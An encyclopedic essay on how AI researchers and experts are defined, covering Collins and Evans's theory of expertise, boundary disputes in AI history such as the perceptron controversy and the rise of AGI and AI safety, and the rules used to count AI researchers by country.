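# Who counts as an AI researcher: credentials, years of experience and the right to speak on AI risk

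## Researcher, expert and credential

An AI researcher is someone who does research on artificial intelligence (AI), the field that studies and builds computer systems able to do things that otherwise take human intelligence, such as using language or recognising images. No law restricts the title, no examination leads to it and no official body keeps a list of the people who hold it. The title still matters in public debate, where pollsters survey "AI experts", campaigners collect researchers' signatures for open letters, and governments appoint researchers to advise them on AI risk. AI risk is the possibility of serious harm from AI, ranging from criminal misuse to human extinction. People disagree about who should count as a researcher or expert for these purposes, partly because they are answering different questions.

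### Where AI researchers work and publish

Universities produce most AI papers. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual statistical survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), counted about 258,000 AI publications in computer science for 2024. Among papers whose authors' employers could be identified, 68.1% came from academia, 12.4% from government institutions, 11.5% from industry and 4.6% from non-profits.

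The research organisation Epoch AI keeps a hand-picked list of notable AI models, which it chooses for technical advance, historical importance or citations. For 2025, the list has 87 models from industry, one from academia and a handful from collaborations and other bodies. Most of the industry models come from a few companies, including the frontier labs, which train the most capable models. OpenAI had 19 and Google 12. Smaller independent groups, such as the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, also do research. Defining AI researchers by leading models will therefore mostly pick out company staff, rather than the professors and students who mostly make up the group defined by papers.

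Researchers in machine learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from data, give conference papers a weight that most other sciences reserve for journal articles. The best-known conferences are NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. Authors submit a full paper, other researchers referee it, and the organisers use the referees' reports to decide whether to accept it. According to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025), the main track received 21,575 valid submissions that year and accepted 5,290, or 24.52%. A small group of senior researchers could not referee that many papers, and NeurIPS (2025) listed 21,921 technical reviewers for the round, slightly more than one for every submission.

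Many authors also post their work on arXiv, a preprint server where researchers can put papers before peer review or without ever seeking it. Stanford HAI counted about 62,000 AI publications in such repositories in 2024, about 62,000 at conferences and about 124,000 in journals. People outside the field also read AI papers, and the conferences encourage this. NeurIPS (2026) now asks for a plain-language summary of each accepted paper, in up to 150 words, with journalists and policymakers in mind.

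Unlike medicine and law, AI research has no public register of its practitioners. A doctor needs a licence to practise, anyone can check who holds one, and a regulator can take it away. An accepted conference paper shows only that referees approved of that paper. Anyone counting AI researchers therefore has to choose a definition first. Stanford HAI reported 220,520 AI authors and inventors in the United States in 2025, using data from Zeki, a firm that identifies people by visible output such as papers, datasets and models. Of those people, 42% hold a doctorate, so requiring one would exclude more than half of them. Researchers themselves disagree about who belongs to the field, and each of the usual tests (publications, degrees, job titles) admits a different group.

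### Three questions

Even in medicine, a licence establishes only that someone belongs to the profession. A licensed dermatologist may not know whether a particular heart operation is wise. In arguments about AI, people often treat three questions as one: who does AI research, who knows enough to judge a given claim, and who should be heard in public.

A doctoral student who makes image-recognition software run faster does AI research, but may know no more than most people about whether a chatbot could help an amateur grow a dangerous virus, which depends largely on laboratory virology. A funding officer who has spent years reading proposals and arguing with applicants may well be able to tell whether an experiment will work without ever having run one. An illustrator whose pictures a company used to train an image generator has a fair claim to be heard when legislators write rules about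 training data, even though the illustrator does no AI research and may not know how the generator works.

An expert is someone who knows much more than most people about a particular question, so calling someone an expert means little without naming the question.

In *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002), the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans, of Cardiff University, distinguished people's right to be heard because of what they know from their right to be heard because a decision affects them. Scientists have both rights, but the first covers only their own specialism. On technical questions outside it, Collins and Evans grouped scientists with the general public, and they called the habit of granting them wider authority misleading and damaging.

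Collins, Evans and Weinel (2016), in *Expertise revisited II*, described the same split as two phases of a decision, which can run side by side. The technical phase produces knowledge about the world, and people qualify for it through relevant knowledge or experience. The political phase deals with preferences and priorities, and anyone with a stake in the outcome qualifies. Citizens can send a representative, but experts cannot send a stand-in who knows less. They argue that in a democracy the political phase takes priority, and that ministers may overrule their experts provided they do not misrepresent how far the experts agree.

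The scheme is harder to apply than it sounds, because someone has to decide which knowledge is relevant, and the wording of the problem can settle that in advance. Collins and his co-authors' standard case comes from the sociologist Brian Wynne, who studied hill farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England, after fallout from the 1986 Chernobyl disaster contaminated their pastures. Government scientists treated the problem as one of how radioactive isotopes interact with soil and vegetation, and the farmers had nothing to offer on that question. But the practical problem was how to keep sheep on radioactive hills, and the farmers knew how the sheep behaved and where the rainwater went. They had also farmed for decades beside the Windscale-Sellafield nuclear plant. Collins and Evans judged that the farmers knew more in some respects than the government scientists, who were reluctant to take their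 advice.

Established experts can badly misjudge which fields are relevant. Collins and colleagues proposed leaving the choice to a mixed group of specialists and social scientists who study expertise. That is a reasonable idea, though it gives part of the decision to people in Collins and colleagues' own line of work.

### Credentials, tenure and proxies

The farmers had no certificate. A credential is a public marker offered as evidence of expertise, such as a degree, post, prize, publication or citation count. Tenure here means the number of years a person has worked in a field, not a permanent university post. Both are proxies, which are easy to observe and stand in for something that isn't. People have good reason to rely on proxies, because checking someone's knowledge of a subject directly takes a fair amount of that knowledge.

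Proxies for expertise can exclude people who have it and include people who don't. The farmers had the knowledge but lacked the credential. People can also accumulate years of tenure without gaining knowledge. Collins and Evans give the example of someone who has enormous experience of lying in bed in the morning but is no expert at it, because anybody could do it as well on the first attempt.

### Doing a science and talking it

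Collins and Evans also distinguished two kinds of expertise that credentials tend to blur. Contributory expertise is the ability to do the work of a field, such as running experiments, doing calculations and writing papers. Interactional expertise is the ability to discuss the field competently with the people who do that work, without doing the work oneself. The idea grew out of their own work as sociologists of science, who have to learn enough of a science to follow it but hardly ever practise it.

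Collins is the main example. In 1972 he began interviewing physicists who were looking for gravitational waves, faint ripples in space and time, and from the mid-1990s he spent about ten years attending nearly all their conferences. "I can talk it, but I can't do it," he said in Times Higher Education's *Expert opinions*. He could not do the calculations or help to build a detector.

In *Studies of Expertise and Experience*, Collins (2016) goes further than the 2002 definition and argues that someone who has learned a field's language through long immersion can make sound technical judgements in it. He reasons that in a large science, each specialist practises one or two techniques and follows everyone else's through conversation. An outsider who has only the conversation therefore lacks the one or two techniques a specialist would practise, out of a great many, and is not much worse off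 than a newcomer to the field. Committees that choose between technical options also work by talking rather than experimenting.

Collins tested this with an imitation game, modelled on Alan Turing's test for machine intelligence. A gravitational-wave physicist set seven non-mathematical questions, which Collins and another physicist in the field answered by email. Nine more specialists read the unsigned answers, knowing that one set came from Collins. Seven could not tell which set was his, and two picked Collins as the physicist.

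A second round, in 2015, is more informative because other people took the test too. *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2016) reports their marks out of 32 on eight new questions. The astronomers and astrophysicists worked in the same department as the specialists, and the two social scientists who answered already knew Collins's work.

| Who answered | Marked by four gravitational-wave physicists | Marked by two physicists from other specialisms | Marked by two social scientists new to the subject |
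|---|---|---|---|
| Three gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 22 | 19 |
| Harry Collins | 25 | 18 | 20 |
| Three astronomers and astrophysicists | 19 | 18 | 17 |
| Two social scientists | 17 | 18 | 19 |

Specialists scored Collins close to themselves and well above the astronomers, who had physics credentials and colleagues down the corridor working on gravitational waves. The astronomers barely beat the social scientists. The scores depended as much on who was marking as on who was being marked. Outside physicists saw some difference between the specialists and everyone else, while social scientists new to the subject gave all four groups nearly the same score. People without the knowledge could not tell who had it, which is why they fall back on credentials.

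These are tiny numbers, and Collins organised the test, took it himself and wrote it up. Answering set questions is also easier than judging a new result that specialists disagree about. But the gap between the specialists and physicists in neighbouring fields is wide enough to make "a physicist" a poor answer to who can judge a claim about gravitational waves, and "an AI researcher" is at least as broad a category.

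The 2015 test also showed that some of Collins's knowledge was out of date. One question was about which sources of noise a detector avoids by going underground. Collins thought the specialists had answered it wrongly. After many inquiries, he found that his own explanation, changes in air density caused by wind, had been right a decade earlier, but physicists had since concluded that small seismic ripples in the ground were the serious problem. He had known the field for more than forty years by then, but interactional expertise fades without regular contact, however long someone's tenure.

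Collins felt that he had lost, above all, his sense of whom to take seriously. He illustrates that skill with a 1996 paper by Joseph Weber, a physicist whose earlier claims to have detected gravitational waves had caused a long controversy. Collins asked others in the community about the paper and found that he was the only one who had read it. Weber's standing had sunk so low that his colleagues ignored the work. An outsider who found the paper in a library could not have known this, because it looked like any other physics paper. It still passed arXiv's automatic screening in 2015.

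The border between the two kinds of expertise is unclear. Collins and colleagues admit that they cannot place peer reviewers, who seldom practise the exact techniques they judge but plainly contribute to the science. Managers of big projects are also hard to classify. Collins and Evans thought that a good manager needs to have done research in a related science, to know from experience what a contribution involves.

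### What machine-learning authors mean by "expert"

AI researchers frequently use the word "expert" in their papers because they often hire doctors, engineers or linguists to label data and check a system's output. In *What Makes An Expert?* (2024), Mark Díaz of Google Research and Angela Smith of the University of Texas at Austin asked what made these people experts. They searched the titles in dblp, a bibliography of more than six million computer-science publications, for phrases such as "domain expert", "human expert" and "non-expert". They dropped search terms that brought in irrelevant results, excluded books, theses, reviews and opinion pieces, and kept 112 papers that described building a machine-learning system. They read each one for its stated or implied definition of expertise.

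Of the 112 papers, 51 gave no explicit criteria for experts or non-experts. Díaz and Smith could sometimes work out a definition from the study's design. One paper described a system tested on "experts in biology" who were three graduate students and an undergraduate. For 29 papers, Díaz and Smith could find no definition at all.

When authors gave a basis for calling someone an expert, it was usually a credential or a job, such as being a board-certified dermatologist. Some used years of experience, including one team that wanted maintenance engineers with more than ten. Authors rarely counted knowledge gained outside formal training. Díaz and Smith point to an exception in which researchers asked both social-work graduate students and local residents to label tweets that might foreshadow violence. The residents spotted references to gang disputes that the students missed, even though people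 from the community had taught the students the task.

The review covers the experts whom AI researchers consult, so it does not directly measure how well AI researchers know their own subject. It also searched only titles, so it missed papers that mention experts only in the text. This probably makes the field look better than it is, because the authors it did cover thought expertise important enough to put in their titles, and nearly half of them still did not say what they meant by it.

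## How AI researchers have drawn the boundaries of their field

Even researchers who leave the word "expert" undefined decide whose work belongs to their field each time they accept a paper or fill a post. Sociologists call what members of a field say and do to separate it from what they regard as outside it "boundary-work", a term from Thomas Gieryn's *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science* (1983).

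Philosophers had long looked for a feature that distinguishes science from everything else, such as having theories that can be refuted, but had not agreed on one. Gieryn, a sociologist at Indiana University, pointed out that people drew the line every day anyway. School administrators taught chemistry and left out alchemy, and the US National Science Foundation funded some physicists but no psychics. He therefore studied the boundary as a practical problem for scientists, who could gain or lose money, jobs and authority depending on where it was drawn.

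### Why scientists draw lines

Gieryn found scientists drawing boundaries to take over authority that others held, to expel rivals, and to protect their work from outside control.

John Tyndall, a physicist who lectured at the Royal Institution in Victorian London, wanted some of the Church's authority over questions about nature. He also wanted public money for science, at a time when many Britons credited industrial progress to self-taught mechanics. He described science as empirical and useful when distinguishing it from religion, but as theoretical and worth supporting for its own sake, like the study of Homer, when distinguishing it from the mechanics' work.

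In the early 1800s, phrenologists claimed to read people's characters from the bumps on their skulls, and until about 1820 the public took them for legitimate scientists. Edinburgh's anatomists wanted to expel these rivals from science and argued that only trained specialists could judge claims about the brain. The university refused its chair of logic to George Combe, the leading local phrenologist, and the Royal Society of Edinburgh rarely allowed phrenology on its programme.

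Gieryn's example of protecting autonomy comes from 1982, when the Reagan administration wanted to restrict the circulation of research that might help the Soviet military. A panel of the US National Academy of Sciences replied that universities did basic research, which had contributed very little to Soviet strength. In the same report, the panel reminded legislators that American technology depended on basic research.

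Gieryn did not think any of these people were lying. Science is both theoretical and practical, and they stressed whichever side suited the occasion. Boundary-work in a dispute therefore doesn't show that the boundary was in the wrong place. The anatomists had professional reasons for wanting to exclude phrenologists, but they were also right about phrenology.

### The name "artificial intelligence"

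AI researchers began drawing boundaries when they named their field. In 1955 John McCarthy, a young mathematician at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire, and three colleagues asked the Rockefeller Foundation to fund a summer workshop on what they called artificial intelligence, which met in 1956. The subject was already part of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, which the mathematician Norbert Wiener had named in the 1940s. McCarthy later wrote that he chose the new term partly to escape association with cybernetics. He thought its concentration on analogue feedback was misguided, and he wanted neither to accept Wiener as a guru nor to have to argue with him.

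Money mattered too. Shazeda Ahmed, who studies the AI safety community at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), said in *Episode 101* of the philosophy podcast Overthink that the phrase "artificial intelligence" was basically a marketing term that McCarthy came up with when he wanted Rockefeller funding. Her source was a history by Chris Wiggins and Matt Jones. The two explanations are compatible, because a group that wants its own grants has to show a funder that it isn't a branch of an older field.

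McCarthy and his colleagues competed with cyberneticists for leadership of research on machine intelligence by naming their field "artificial intelligence" and choosing whom to invite to the Dartmouth workshop. The split left it unclear where machines modelled on the brain belonged. Seymour Papert, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), later retold the standard history as a fairy tale in *One AI or Many?*, on the site Daily Papert. In his version, cybernetics had two daughters, a natural one who resembled the brain and an artificial one. Papert acknowledged that he was not neutral, because he had a part in the story.

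### Perceptrons and the long exile of neural networks

The natural daughter was the neural network, a system of simple connected units loosely modelled on nerve cells. In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built the perceptron, a neural network that learned from examples by adjusting the strength, or weight, of its connections. The main competitor to neural networks was symbolic AI, whose programs followed explicit rules for manipulating symbols. Papert belonged to the symbolic side, as did Marvin Minsky, his colleague at MIT and one of McCarthy's three co-organisers. In 1969 they published *Perceptrons*, a book of proofs about what such machines could not do.

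A simple perceptron with two inputs, each 0 or 1, multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and outputs 1 if the total exceeds a threshold. Its best-known limit is that it cannot compute exclusive-or, which requires an output of 1 only when exactly one input is 1.

- When both inputs are 0, the total is 0 and the output should be 0, so the threshold cannot be below 0.
- When only one input is 1, the output should be 1, so each weight must exceed the threshold by itself.
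- When both inputs are 1, the total is the sum of the two weights. Each exceeds a threshold of at least 0, so the sum does too, and the machine gives 1 where it should give 0.

No choice of weights avoids this. Adding a layer of units between input and output does, but researchers in the 1960s had no widely known way to train a network with several layers. Minsky and Papert expected that this extension of perceptrons would also be sterile, though this was a judgement they had not proved.

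Many people nevertheless came to believe that Minsky and Papert's book had shown that neural networks could make no further progress and that researchers had to abandon them. The sociologist Mikel Olazaran (1996) calls this the official history in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*. He argues that it resulted from the rise of symbolic AI as an established field, with its own system for allocating resources and its own structure of authority. Among researchers closer to the work, the proofs were open to several interpretations. When neural networks revived in the late 1980s, after a practical method for training several layers had spread, people in the field rewrote the official history, although the theorems had not changed.

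The leaders of symbolic AI excluded neural network research from the field by using sound mathematics, conclusions that went well beyond it, and their influence over funding. Both research money and the right to define AI were at stake. The episode resembles the expulsion of the phrenologists, except that the neural network researchers already held respectable scientific posts and their approach later prevailed, with neural networks now underlying all the leading AI models.

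A commenter on *The Perceptron Controversy*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, argues that the field did not waste twenty years, because the hardware of the time was inadequate. Early computers needed very little circuitry because they reused it for every step of a program, whereas a neural network built in hardware needs a great many units and connections at once. Building useful networks two decades sooner would probably have been unaffordable. The commenter gives no figures for what a useful network would have needed, so this remains a plausible guess. If it is right, the sceptics were largely correct about the limits of neural networks at the time, though they underestimated what the networks could eventually do.

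### Artificial general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work that people can, though definitions vary. The computer scientists Ben Goertzel and Shane Legg helped to spread the term in the early 2000s to distinguish their aim from "narrow" AI built for one task. They had trouble getting a hearing at the main conferences, and an annual AGI conference began in Memphis in 2008. Mainstream researchers treated AGI as speculation while its supporters advertised how it differed from narrow AI, so both groups helped to separate AGI from the rest of the field.

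The aim went back to at least 1955, when McCarthy and his colleagues proposed that a machine could in principle simulate every feature of intelligence. By the 2000s, after several rounds of unkept promises, many AI researchers preferred problems with measurable results, and using a phrase that stated the founders' ambition could harm a career. Popular culture made this worse. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda on how AI might cause human extinction, notes that the idea first became popular as a science-fiction trope and suggests that sensational press coverage had put some academics off the subject.

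Companies then moved the boundary through their resources rather than by academic argument. Legg, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010 with the stated goal of AGI, and Google bought it in 2014. OpenAI and others followed with the same aim. The companies could pay for very large models, hire the people to build them and describe the work however they liked. Universities had little say once nearly all notable models came from industry. UC Santa Cruz (2025) advertised a talk by Ahmed on how AGI had gone from a niche thought experiment to something that policymakers and news media treat as inevitable.

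Émile Torres, who spent ten years in the movements around AGI and is now one of their harshest critics, told Justin Hendrix in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (2024) that the profit motive explains at most half of what the leading AI companies do, and that the rest comes from futurist ideas about transcending human limits that their founders adopted. Torres thinks almost nobody would be talking about AGI today without those ideas. The founders' early interest in them is well known, but nobody can check what would have happened otherwise, and the 1955 proposal suggests that the ambition to build AGI would have arisen anyway.

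The early AGI researchers were right that generality was worth aiming at, but many of them were wrong about how to achieve it. Many of the designs at their first conferences joined separate modules for memory, reasoning and learning into a system planned by hand, whereas the companies got their results mostly by training enormous neural networks.

### AI ethics and AI safety

AI ethics and AI safety both developed partly outside computer science and have had to argue for a place in AI research. People in AI ethics mostly study harms that existing systems cause, such as biased hiring or wrongful arrests after face-recognition errors. People in AI safety have mostly worried about catastrophe from more capable future systems, although they disagree about whether that should define the subject. The worry is nearly as old as the field. Wiener, whose subject, cybernetics, McCarthy had wanted to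 get away from, voiced it in 1960. *Contesting AI Safety*, published by Tech Policy Press, quotes his warning that the dominance of the machine was coming "nearer and nearer".

Researchers in AI ethics have their own conference, the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, but the field did not accept everyone concerned with ethics on equal terms. *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor* (2024), which draws on 75 interviews with people who work on AI, found that ethics work gained legitimacy when it used numbers and automated tools, but not when it was based on people's lived experience. Ethics researchers became more acceptable to computer scientists by adopting their methods, and those who could not or would not do so remained outsiders.

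Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, of the research institute Data & Society, ran into a similar limit. They told Hendrix that they knew of many papers on power in the AI industry that had struggled to find a publisher. Referees had objected to authors naming power, being negative about the community or generalising about people. A conference had rejected Burrell's own paper, and she and Metcalf gathered several such papers into a 2024 special issue of *First Monday*. This account comes from the rejected authors, and overgeneralising can be a good reason to reject a paper. Still, computer scientists have an obvious interest in keeping criticism of their field out of their own conferences, which is close to what Gieryn meant by protecting autonomy.

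AI safety had a more obscure start and richer backers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer without a degree, co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000, and his essays drew many people to alignment, the problem of making AI act according to human values. According to *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021), AI safety still had no conference of its own, only workshops and panels at the big AI meetings. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* quotes David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, as saying that most academics regarded the subject as "very fringe" until quite recently. Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of language models at Harvard, compared academics' suspicion to how people feel about someone trying to recruit them to a religion.

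Safety researchers whom academics had kept out responded by building their own institutions. Much of their money comes from donors linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or effort. One of these donors, Coefficient Giving, has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024. (Transformer discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder.) Researchers often publish on LessWrong or on its more selective offshoot, the Alignment Forum. The Forum's moderators say that working on alignment professionally is not enough to become a member, and that applicants have to earn the trust of existing members, for instance by posting good work on LessWrong.

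Separate institutions have practical advantages. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, a long time when new models appear so often. But the separation also wastes effort. Some researchers who study language models complain that newcomers to interpretability, the study of how AI systems work inside, ignore the established conferences and reinvent existing methods.

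### A study of the AI safety community, and a reply

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), from the same special issue of *First Monday*, is the fullest sociological account of this community. Ahmed and four colleagues from Princeton asked how its members develop and maintain it. They used the concept of an epistemic culture, the habits by which a group produces and judges knowledge. Ahmed told Overthink that the team began in 2022 with the FTX Future Fund, a charity of the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, and looked at who was doing AI safety work. They then analysed web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions.

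Ahmed and colleagues concluded that several overlapping groups had merged into one community with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. The groups included effective altruists; longtermists, who give great weight to the welfare of people in the distant future; and students of existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. The study describes how recruitment and research support each other. A computer-science student might read about AI risk in a campus group, find advice and friends on a forum, take a job at an AI company and keep using the forum's research there. Ahmed and colleagues argue that the community's ideas reach public debate from many directions because its members work in companies, universities and policy organisations. Most members whose backgrounds Ahmed described to Overthink had studied computer science, engineering, mathematics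 or statistics, with some from philosophy and physics, and many of them would count as AI researchers by almost any test.

The study is good evidence that the community shares a culture and sources of money, but much weaker evidence that this culture leads people to false conclusions. Ahmed and her colleagues chose not to examine parallel communities such as AI ethics in depth, so they cannot say whether safety researchers are unusually closed. Most sciences have favourite funders, friendships and a reading list. Ahmed told Overthink that AI safety work often skips peer review and that many researchers contest it as pseudo-scientific, the label scientists have traditionally used to expel rivals. The contributors to the *First Monday* issue had also refereed one another's papers, as Burrell explained to Hendrix. That doesn't discredit their work, but people who object to safety researchers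 reviewing their friends should be willing to consider the same objection to their own reviewing.

Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University replied from the alignment side in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026). Navaie concedes a good deal to the critics and argues that alignment researchers should face stricter standards than other AI researchers. A demonstration is enough to show that a system can do something, but a researcher who claims that a system is safe has to rule out rare and catastrophic failures, which the system may hide during testing. Navaie proposes a code of eight principles, including independent verification, that would let outsiders check a safety claim regardless of the researchers' motives or friendships.

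In a pilot, Navaie checked ten alignment papers for signs of good practice. Nine discussed their limitations in substance, but none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external test of its main claim. With only ten papers, the true share citing such a check could still be as high as 28%. One person did all the coding, and the test is harsh because a new paper can seldom cite a replication of itself. Navaie also lists limited independent verification among the habits of mainstream AI research, so a comparison group of ordinary machine-learning papers might have scored just as badly.

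Other researchers dispute that AI safety is a single community. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) reviewed mostly peer-reviewed research and found a large body of practical safety work on current systems, such as making them harder to fool. The paper raises the concern that tying safety to existential risk shuts out people who do this work for other reasons. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) propose counting as AI safety any research project that aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems. Their definition would put studies of bias and privacy in the same field as studies of human extinction, and would make many of the people Ahmed describes a minority in a field they helped to name.

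In practice, the line between AI safety and the rest of AI has already blurred. *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a sociology paper from August 2026, maps who publishes with whom in AI safety and finds that people with "hybrid credentials" link universities with companies. Students are also moving into the field. Applications to MATS, which pairs newcomers with safety researchers, rose about twentyfold over three years, according to Transformer.

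### When excluded people turn out to be right

Neural networks came back into favor, companies made AGI a business goal, and AI safety became a popular subject for students. Some people infer from these changes that exclusion from a field is no evidence against an idea. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum makes a related appeal to track record in its title, *The AI people have been right a lot*.

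The inference fails because it relies only on the excluded ideas that people remember. To take invented numbers, suppose a field considers 1,000 new ideas, of which 50 are right, and excludes 90% of the wrong ones and 20% of the right ones. It will exclude 865 ideas, ten of which are right. Those ten would be enough to write many books about, but an excluded idea chosen at random would have only about a 1% chance of being right, down from 5% before the field judged it. Exclusion would be uninformative only if the field excluded right and wrong ideas at the same rate.

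Nobody has the figures to work this out for AI or for science in general. Historians write about reversals because they make good stories, while most rejected ideas leave little trace. A fair count would also have to include ideas that the field accepted and later dropped. Combe, the phrenologist, compared himself to Galileo, Harvey and Newton, who were also rejected by their contemporaries, but he was wrong. Even his case is not clear-cut, because psychologists later adopted some ideas from phrenology's founder, Franz Joseph Gall, without accepting phrenologists into their field.

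An exclusion deserves more weight when the people making it have checked the claims they reject. The philosopher William Hamilton tested Combe's claim that the cerebellum, a part of the brain that Combe linked to sexual activity, was larger in men than in women. He found the opposite. Combe replied that phrenology was an "estimative" science rather than an exact one, and given that reply, the exclusion of phrenology deserves a lot of weight. Minsky and Papert had checked one class of machine thoroughly and guessed about the rest, so their verdict deserved weight only for that class. Many academics who dismissed alignment seem to have been reacting to its science-fiction associations and its missionary tone, so their dismissal is weak evidence about whether advanced AI will be hard to control.

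The acceptance of safety researchers needs the same scrutiny. They now have money, students and the attention of governments, but they could have gained these by being right, by being well funded, or by working on a subject that suddenly became important. One sceptical reader of *The AI people have been right a lot* doubted that they deserve credit even for making the idea of dangerous superintelligent machines familiar, since *2001: A Space Odyssey* came out in 1968.

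## Publications, degrees and job titles as tests of membership

Different rules for counting AI researchers can give very different totals. The data company Digital Science counts 51,000 active AI researchers in China and 14,000 in the United States, according to iFeng's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026). Another count, published on the Chinese news site NetEase, gives China about 52,000 and the United States more than 63,000. The totals for China are close, but the second US total is more than four times the first, which puts the United States ahead of China instead of behind it. Stanford HAI's broader count for the United States is 220,520.

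The usual rules rely on conference papers, preprints, citations, doctorates, research jobs or what people call themselves.

### Authorship at a selective conference

The strictest common rule counts only people who have had a paper accepted at a selective conference. The conference publishes their names, so listing them costs almost nothing, but finding out who they are is expensive. MacroPolo, a think tank that tracked AI talent until it closed in 2025, looked up authors' careers on LinkedIn and personal websites. According to its *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*, staff traced only 867 authors, from 186 randomly chosen NeurIPS 2022 papers, because tracing everyone would have taken too much time and money.

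Damien Ma and Binyi Yang revived the project in *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, which the Carnegie Endowment published in September 2026. They used the 25,677 people who wrote the 5,823 papers at NeurIPS 2025 to represent the world's elite AI researchers, whom they call the "Navy Seals" of the field. Of those they traced, 41% worked in China and 34% in the United States. In 2022 the United States had led China by 46% to 27%. Peking University replaced Google as the top institution. Tsinghua University came second and South Korea's KAIST third, according to Stan's *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (2026).

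Ma and Yang traced 10,280 authors, or 40% of the total. They took self-reported career histories from OpenReview, which NeurIPS uses to handle submissions, and processed them with AI coding tools and human checks. MacroPolo's sample was random, whereas this one consists of people who keep a full profile. It over-represents academia and under-represents industry, as Hindustan Times' *The two-horse AI talent race* points out. Ma and Yang say this imbalance affects the direction of the results for Europe but not for the United States or China.

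China leads by only about 700 people among the 10,280 authors. If the United States led by about five percentage points among the 15,397 authors whom Ma and Yang did not trace, the two countries would be level. Errors of that size are possible, because The Economist also counted authors at NeurIPS 2025 and found that 51% had started out in China, according to iFeng, while Ma and Yang put the share with a Chinese first degree at 57%.

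The change since 2022 is more certain. The two countries' relative positions shifted by 26 points, far more than the difference between the two counts. Hindustan Times reports 3,153 traced authors for 2022, so Ma and Yang also seem to have recalculated that year's figures rather than reusing MacroPolo's small sample.

It is less clear that the people in the study are an elite. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) used NeurIPS authors to represent roughly the top 20% of AI researchers, apparently because the conference accepted about a quarter of the papers it received. But a researcher who submits several papers can have a much higher chance of becoming a NeurIPS author. Someone whose name is on ten submissions, each with an independent 25% chance, has a 94% chance of getting at least one accepted. The number of NeurIPS authors also rose from 9,617 in 2022 to 25,677 in 2025,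 and the number of outstanding researchers is unlikely to have grown that fast. MacroPolo limited its "most elite" group to the 955 authors whose papers the organisers had picked for talks in 2022.

A count based on a single conference also misses people who published elsewhere that year, such as someone with three papers at ICML and none at NeurIPS. It counts the ninth author of a NeurIPS paper as fully as the first. MacroPolo divided credit more carefully in its ranking of institutions. Each paper was worth one point, split equally among its authors, so the employer of one author out of nine got a ninth of a point.

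### Research that companies don't publish

Unpublished research doesn't count in such a ranking. Google could have lost first place because its staff did less research, because it let them publish less, or because universities published more. No public source measures how much research the frontier labs withhold, so outsiders can't tell whether Google would still be first if every company published everything.

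The same problem affects the comparison between countries. If the traced authors are typical, China's lead across all 25,677 authors is about 1,800 people. The big American labs employ thousands of technical staff, and the count leaves out those without a NeurIPS paper that year. Their number could easily exceed China's lead, but Chinese companies have such staff too, and no source shows which country's total would rise more if they were all counted.

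Leaving these people out would be reasonable if unpublished work were not science, as Yann LeCun claimed in May 2024 during a public quarrel with Elon Musk. LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks, was then chief AI scientist at Meta and a professor at New York University. Musk had just raised $6 billion for his AI company, xAI. EMEA Tribune (2024), reprinting a Wall Street Journal article, quotes the posts. LeCun mocked Musk as an employer, and Musk asked him what science he had done in the past five years. LeCun replied that he had published more than 80 technical papers since January 2022. Musk told him that this was nothing and that he was going soft.

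The next day LeCun wrote, "if it's not published, it's definitely not science." Musk called this one of the dumbest things anyone had ever said, according to Benzinga's *Elon Musk Mocks Meta AI Chief*. LeCun explained that research had to be correct and reproducible to count as science, and that colleagues could check this only if the researcher published enough detail. He added that nobody would build on unpublished work and that its author would die bitter and forgotten.

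After more criticism, LeCun made a narrower claim, that research will probably have no impact if it isn't published in some way. In early June, VentureBeat reports, he also accepted that companies may be able to develop products without publishing, but he still thought forward-looking research needed openness.

The narrower claim is about influence, so it does not settle whether people who never publish are researchers. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, devised an encryption method that three academics at MIT independently reinvented and published in 1977. GCHQ kept Cocks's work secret until 1997. He had plainly done research, but LeCun is right that outsiders could not build on it. Frontier labs differ from GCHQ because their unpublished methods reach hundreds of millions of people through products.

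LeCun's count of 80 papers does not show whether any of them mattered. Marcus, a psychologist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, noted that Musk had missed the chance to ask. People who need claims that others can check have good reason to look only at published work, but doing so excludes many of the people who know most about how the newest models work.

### Preprints and citations

A looser rule counts anyone with an AI paper on arXiv. Checking takes a few minutes, though people with the same name can be hard to tell apart. Since arXiv does not referee papers, the rule includes people who once helped with a single project. It excludes most of the company staff that the conference rule excludes, and also older researchers who published in print and never uploaded anything.

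First-time contributors to arXiv need an endorsement from an established researcher (ETV Bharat, 2026). The site's computer-science section now accepts review articles and position papers only after peer review, according to The Decoder. Ordinary research papers, including those on the social effects of technology, are exempt from this requirement. The requirement makes the preprint rule harder on people who mainly write arguments, such as philosophers.

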